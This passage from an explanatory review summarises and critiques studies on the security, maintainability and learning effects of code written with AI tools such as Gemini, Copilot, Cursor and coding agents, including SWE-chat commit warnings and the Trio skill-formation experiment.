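Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.8 of the five faults, compared with 2.1 for those written with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the paid version came close to showing a benefit. The comparison is a little uneven because 12 people with free Gemini, 3 with paid Gemini and 6 without AI had no working program to assess.

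The drop in unsafe password storage is more convincing. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference this large between people with and without AI less than one time in 100, or about one time in 30 after allowing for the five faults tested. Gemini may therefore have helped prevent the fault found in the sports club's website while leaving other faults in most programs.

Nineteen developers mentioned taking steps against SQL injection, which was fairly rare, but only four mentioned request forgery, which affected almost every program. This suggests that people mainly prevented the faults they knew about. But some protections are also easier to add than others. Python's database libraries make safe commands simple to write, while Flask, the web framework in this task, doesn't protect against request forgery unless the developer adds that protection.

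Developers with more programming experience wrote safer code. In the study by Jost and colleagues, about five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a fault by 23% according to the results table, but by 43% according to the text. Even a 43% increase in the odds would mean avoiding less than half an additional fault out of five. They conclude that Gemini can't fully replace programming experience. But they assumed in their statistical model that experience had the same effect with and without AI, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced developers (b3 in the earlier formula).

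*GitHub Copilot and Code Security* (Zare and Assal, 2026) comes closer to testing that, by comparing novice and experienced developers with and without Copilot. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) report in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* that Copilot generally had no effect on the security of either group's code in that study. This is evidence against the ideas that Copilot narrows the security gap between novices and experts and that experts use it to write much safer code. Novices' code may still have been less safe than experts' code, because the gap could have been the same with and without Copilot.

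Security experience helped even less than programming experience in Jost's experiment. Without AI, developers with security experience scored almost the same as those without it (1.81 against 1.80). With paid Gemini, they scored lower (2.00 against 2.68), possibly because people who felt sure of their own knowledge took less of Gemini's advice. The overall difference was not quite significant, and "security experience" could mean a single course. Kudriavtseva et al. found a similar pattern in how 105 developers saw themselves. Novices tended to think AI improved their secure coding, while advanced developers tended to think it made theirs worse.

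As in Mousavi's experiment, people without AI were nearly as confident as those who used it. They rated the security of their programs at 5.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.5 in the Gemini groups.

### Knowing about a risk but not mentioning it

People can also know about a danger and still not mention it to the assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Each chose a task, such as letting users edit their profiles, starting a new project or fixing a program that mixed up different people's uploaded files. The instructions did not mention security.

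None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number who left it out as 12 of 14.) Two developers, in different ways, found security problems that nobody had pointed out.

One developer, who had about a year and a half of professional experience, noticed that the agent's code for editing a profile took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different ID. She had to understand that risk to see that a check was missing. After fixing the upload program, the other developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that flood a server with requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of.

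His question required much less knowledge than her discovery, because he only needed to know that something might be wrong. Asking such a question is the simplest way for a user to catch a fault he didn't think of, but it works only if the model's answer identifies the fault and the user acts on it.

Bappy and colleagues found no relationship between security performance and whether developers had started their careers before or after AI tools became common, but with only two successes among 14 people, the study could hardly have detected one. The study setting may also have made people less careful. One developer was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't be satisfied with it in his real job. Leaving security out of a first prompt isn't always a mistake, since someone may prefer to get the program working and deal with security afterwards. But 12 of the 14 either never returned to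 security or accepted code with faults they hadn't addressed.

### More warnings in vibe-coded commits

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents, drawn from ordinary work on more than 700 public projects. The developers had chosen to use a tool that logs their sessions and records which lines the agent wrote. The figures here come from the September release, which is larger than the first release in April 2026.

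They sorted the work by the agent's share of the committed lines. They ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on the project before and after each commit and counted the security warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit touched.

| Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("human-only") | 25% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
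| Up to 99% ("collaborative") | 34% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 99% or more ("vibe coding") | 41% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced warnings at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits and 3.2 times the rate of collaborative ones. After subtracting the warnings that were fixed, collaborative commits added 0.07 warnings per 1,000 lines and human-only commits added 0.08, so the two look equally safe. The human's part in the work may matter, since collaborative commits should have been clearly worse than human-only ones if agents simply wrote less secure code. But the three groups may also have been doing different tasks.

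The researchers recorded who wrote the code but not who read it, so "vibe coding" here includes developers who read every line and developers who read none. Users in all three groups objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of their prompts, so many were paying at least some attention.

The warnings aren't all equally serious. A third of the new ones come from a single rule, which flags build instructions that refer to an outside component by a version label, because someone could later attach the label to different code. That risk is real but more remote than the risk from a profile page that lets anyone edit anyone else's details. Semgrep looks for risky patterns, so it can easily miss a fault like the second, which comes from a missing check. Semgrep also often disagreed with the human reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison.

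Differences between projects could produce much of the gap. In an invented example, a web shop gets 0.6 new warnings per 1,000 lines and a calculator app gets 0.1, whoever writes the code. If 80% of vibe-coded lines but only 10% of human-written lines go into the shop, vibe-coded lines will average 0.50 warnings per 1,000 and human-written lines 0.15. Vibe coding would appear to produce more than three times as many warnings per line, even though it made no difference within either project.

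Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the type of project and request when they compared the cost of the three ways of working, but they report no such adjustment for security. For example, setting up a new project may involve writing the build instructions that trigger the most common warning, and people may be more willing to leave a new project to an agent. About 16% of the sessions also came from one project owned by the company that makes the logging tool.

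The rates may also rest on very uneven amounts of code. Across all commits, the rate was 0.13 new warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure is an average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of those lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. A few projects could then have a large effect on the vibe-coding rate. The human-only commits would have been very large, and some may have contained imported files or data that rarely set off warnings. Comparing vibe-coded and human-written commits within the same project and file type would be much more informative.

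### The tool, the user's knowledge or the request

People without AI made nearly all the same mistakes, so it is hard to blame the tool alone. In the experiments by Mousavi and Jost, AI left overall security about the same or slightly better. The tools did introduce some faults of their own. One of Jost's participants reported that Gemini's first attempts at a login would have stored passwords in plain text, which he had to notice himself. These experiments used models that have since been replaced by better ones, and a newer model may add more protections without a reminder.

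A lack of knowledge explains more of these missed faults. Developers rarely guarded against request forgery, and none of Mousavi's 44 professionals added the hostname check, even though they knew their code would be judged on security. Experience helped only slightly in Jost's study, which suggests that general programming skill is a poor substitute for knowing about a particular fault.

What users ask for also matters. In Mousavi's experiment, only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. Of the two who raised it themselves, one asked Copilot to review the working Gmail program, received sensible advice and finished without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer contained all three mistakes that the reviewers found in the easier task, including code that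 accepted any certificate. When he asked it to check again, Copilot corrected the certificate mistake.

Mousavi and colleagues then tested such a request more widely by adding one more prompt to 38 of the developers' saved conversations. The prompt asked Copilot to review the code and improve it in line with good security practice. In the easier task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or missing protocol version. It added the hostname check to 42% of the programs and recommended it in nearly half of the others. In the harder task, it gave advice about storing secrets but never mentioned the three protections that every program lacked.

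This is the best evidence that a missing request causes some of the faults, because the code and the earlier conversation stayed the same. However, the researchers didn't try a neutral request to look again, so part of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. The harder task also shows the limit of a general request. A user who knew about the missing protections could have asked for them by name, but most of these developers seem to have lacked that knowledge. A specification has the same weakness, since it can include only the security rules that its author thinks of or that a model suggests while helping to write it.

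The protection that developers most often got right was one they did not need to know about or ask for. Java's encryption functions check by default that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate, and 41 of the 44 programs for the easier task kept that check. All 44 left out the hostname check, which developers have to add themselves.

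## Does the code stay good when it has to be changed later?

Some weaknesses do no harm until someone has to change the code, unlike a missing hostname check, which is a fault from the day the program is finished. Suppose one version of the sports club's website calculates the membership fee in a single function, and another repeats the calculation on five pages. Both charge the right amount and pass the same tests. When the club introduces a student rate, the developer of the second version has to find all five copies, and any page she misses will keep charging students the full fee.

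Most experiments grade code as soon as people finish it, so they can miss problems that appear only when someone has to change it. Critics argue that the main problem with AI-written code is that it works at first but people later struggle to understand and extend it. When researchers tested this by having developers extend code that other people had written, they found no clear difference between code written with AI and code written without it. Studies of real projects have found more warnings and more complexity after teams adopted AI tools, but much of the increase came from having more code.

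### Handing the code to a stranger

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI*, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. About half of them extended the recipe search to take time into account, producing 39 working versions with AI and 37 without. The other 75 each received one of these versions at random and extended the search to cover cost, without using AI.

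| After the newcomers' changes | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Newcomers' rating of their own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains hard-to-follow patterns, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells it. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. None of the differences was statistically significant.

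The trial could have missed a difference that matters in practice. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 newcomers but had only 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large. (A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary from person to person.) The chance fell to 57% for a difference of half a standard deviation and 17% for a fifth of one.

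A large effect on CodeHealth is unlikely, because scores varied so little between programs that 0.66 standard deviations is only about 0.12 points. The effect on time is much less certain, with a confidence interval running from 90 minutes saved on the AI users' code to 38 minutes lost. A loss of 38 minutes would be about a fifth of the other group's median time, enough for a company to notice if it happened on every change.

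The times were also noisy. Nearly half the participants in the whole experiment had not finished without interruption, so the researchers mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' estimates. Participants also had different ideas of how much to do. One newcomer said the actual code changes had probably taken less than five minutes, while another spent about 13 hours, much of it tidying existing code.

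Borg and colleagues assigned the newcomers at random, but the original developers chose whether to use AI, and the group that used it included more Java beginners. If beginners write code that is harder to extend and AI makes code easier to extend, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that adjusted for the original developers' Java skill and experience with AI.

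That analysis found a small benefit from AI use by people who strongly agreed that they habitually programmed with AI. When these habitual users had used AI, the code scored an estimated 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth after the newcomers' changes (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). The score is averaged over about 50 files, and newcomers typically changed only four, so the difference in the relevant files may have been larger. But only 16 of the AI users were habitual users, and the model assumed that the effect could only grow with habit. The newcomers were not clearly faster with habitual users' code.

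The original author's programming skill seemed to matter slightly more. After the newcomers' changes, code first written by advanced Java developers scored 0.16 points higher than code first written by beginners. Before the changes, the two groups' code had differed by only 0.03 points. The better programmers may have left code that was easier to extend in ways the score did not measure, or the later difference may be partly due to chance.

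The kinds of problems also differed in ways the averages don't show. Newcomers who extended the AI users' code were more likely to make an already complicated function worse (55% vs. 31%), but also more likely to simplify one (20% vs. 9%). They more often wrote long compound conditions and less often passed bare numbers and strings from function to function. The researchers compared many patterns, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

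AI also allowed a few people to write far more code. Four of the AI users' versions added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library, and still got the second-highest CodeHealth score of all the original versions. Because CodeHealth is an average, a codebase can score well and still leave the next developer a lot to read. But the median AI user added fewer lines than the median person without AI (123 against 166).

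### Real projects before and after they adopted AI

In ordinary work, people keep adding to the same code for months, so small problems can build up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project.

Like Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in their study of committed instructions, the researchers compared the change in adopting projects with the change in similar ones over the same period. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and were similar in age and in activity over the previous six months.

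This method works only if the projects that adopted Cursor would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. The two groups did follow similar paths before the adoption, which makes this more plausible. But a team might adopt Cursor just as it starts on a big new feature, which would have made the code more complex even without Cursor. Matching projects on their past can't rule this out.

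In the projects that used Cursor, static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 41% relative to the comparison projects, and both stayed higher throughout the six months tracked. Developers added clearly more lines of code only in the first two months. The effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits. This fits with Cursor being the cause, although its heaviest users may also have been building the most.

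Both figures are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as the code grows. In a separate analysis, He and colleagues accounted for the amount of code and found that Cursor had no further effect on warnings, but that complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated the code itself became. Most of the remaining increase came with the extra code, which may also be useful.

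He and colleagues also found that projects tended to add less code after their complexity had risen. They describe a cycle in which fast work produces code that later slows people down. However, they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel out the extra output from Cursor. They therefore think the early burst also faded because some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

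In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They report that warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by roughly 39%. These figures summarize two groups that they analysed separately.

| Change after adopting an agent | No sign of earlier AI tools (401 projects) | Earlier AI code editor (117 projects) |
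|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |

After adopting agents, projects that had already used an AI editor grew more in complexity than their comparison projects, though they didn't add more code. This rise may have begun for some reason other than agents writing more complicated code, because complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, and they had only 73 comparison projects for this group. In the separate study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, complexity rose less in projects with committed instructions for their agents, but this could be because careful teams are more likely to write such instructions and also keep their code simpler.

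### Did the faults fall, or did the code grow?

Software can be hard to change for reasons other than complicated functions. For example, if two parts of a program depend on each other, a developer may be unable to change one without changing the other. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked for this and three other structural faults in 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic AI tools and 77 similar ones that had not. They followed each project from six months before the adoption to six months after.

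The number of faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7% relative to the comparison projects because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%). For example, a project with 100 faults in 50,000 lines has two per thousand. If its developers add 10,000 fault-free lines, the rate drops to 1.7, even though all 100 original faults remain.

The result is still mildly reassuring, because the extra code doesn't seem to have added many structural faults. But the confidence interval for the change in the number of faults runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so faults may have increased almost as fast as the code. The analysis tool also failed on some of the largest projects, where structure may matter most.

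Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI may write more complicated code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts. That would reconcile their result with the Cursor study, but they haven't tested it. They also argue that the code in the Cursor study got worse per line, because warnings rose by 30% while the number of lines added rose by only 28.6%. This argument is weak because the two figures are almost equal, and the second measures how much code people added each month, not how much the whole codebase grew.

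### Ninety days after the merge

Developers might reverse agents' code more often if it caused trouble soon after entering a project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from late 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. The study also checked what happened over the next 90 days to the roughly 26,000 merged pull requests with complete records.

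| Who opened the pull request | Share with a later reversal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only code from Codex and Devin differed significantly from code written by people. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code, and that these measures do not show the feared build-up of maintenance work.

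The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the sample size suggests. For each pull request, Kraishan identified reversals from the messages of later commits to the file it had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone a different change to that file. The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different projects. The human ones came from 810 projects, which contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The Codex figure alone covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of those came from other projects. Those projects may reverse changes less often, regardless of who writes them.

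The result for Devin may not be reliable either. When Rahman and colleagues stopped treating lines in the same project as independent, they lost most of their evidence that developers change Devin's code sooner than human code. Kraishan treated every pull request as independent, so a few projects that reverse many changes could strongly influence the result.

Per-line counts are misleading here too. Claude Code's pull requests needed the fewest later commits for their size, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people's. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. This difference in size accounts for most of the gap, since the raw number of later commits was nearly the same.

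### Do these results conflict?

The findings of Borg's experiment and the project studies can both be true. Borg and colleagues had everyone build the same feature, so AI had little chance to affect how much software people produced, except for the few who wrote thousands of extra lines. In a real project, a team that works faster with AI may build features it would otherwise have left out. The project would then have more code, warnings and total complexity, even if each new function is as good as the old ones.

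Small problems could also build up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that every change made with AI leaves the code 1% more complicated than it needs to be. Nobody would notice this after one change, and an experiment with 75 people couldn't detect it, but after 40 changes the code would be about 49% more complicated. Borg's experiment therefore can't rule out a slow decline. The project studies don't establish one either, because total complexity can also rise just because a project is growing.

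The studies also measured different things. Borg timed people as they changed code, which is close to what the critics care about. The project studies used software to count patterns that often make code harder to change, but a complicated function does little harm if nobody ever has to change it. As He and colleagues point out, complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may not suit code from an AI.

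The tools are a less convincing explanation. Participants in Borg's experiment mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT in late 2024, while the projects had switched to Cursor and agents. Agents can change many files before anyone reads the result, so faults may build up faster. However, all these tools are now old, and the newcomers in Borg's experiment had to work without AI. A developer today would probably ask an agent to make the next change. Agents may handle a large codebase better than people do, or they may copy its faults. None of these studies tested this.

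The evidence suggests that AI has led projects to accumulate more code, and that the code is at most slightly more complicated. It only weakly supports the claim that AI-written code is much harder for the next person to change.

### When the user learns less

Code can also become harder to change because nobody understands it. Borg's experiment gave the code only to newcomers, so it didn't test how well the people who wrote the code would have managed. In Balepur's extension task, students returned to their own code, and weaker understanding seemed to cancel out the advantage of starting with a better program.

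*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it. The participants were 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

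InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper's 17% drop is therefore a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. AI users did not finish significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by working out what had gone wrong. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, the people without AI scored higher on average.

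Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
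| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people who used the chatbot to understand the code averaged about 69%, about the same as those without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to interfere with learning, but the groups were tiny and people chose how to use it. Someone curious about a library may be more likely to ask for explanations, and may also learn more even without them. In Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code did not understand it better than the rest.

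If the loss of learning is real and lasts, it could make people worse at planning and checking later. A developer who has never understood how Trio handles errors may not think to mention error handling in a specification. She may also not notice when an agent gets it wrong, because the AI users had learned least about debugging. A team could then have good tests and a careful review process but nobody who knows which faults to look for.

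Shen and Tamkin did not test any of this directly, because they did not ask anyone to plan, review or extend a program after the tasks. They gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later or learn from using Trio every day. The participants also had less reason to learn the library than someone who needs it for a job. The quiz also doesn't show that AI users wrote worse software. All 26 of them finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

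Other experiments had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they had to work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated pattern in which AI improves people's immediate results but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending largely on how the help works. It does not claim that AI has already been shown to reduce learning on a large scale.

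*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers the longest period, tracking 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but not if they had qualified for one of two major contests that ban AI. The qualifiers may simply have been people who used AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising.
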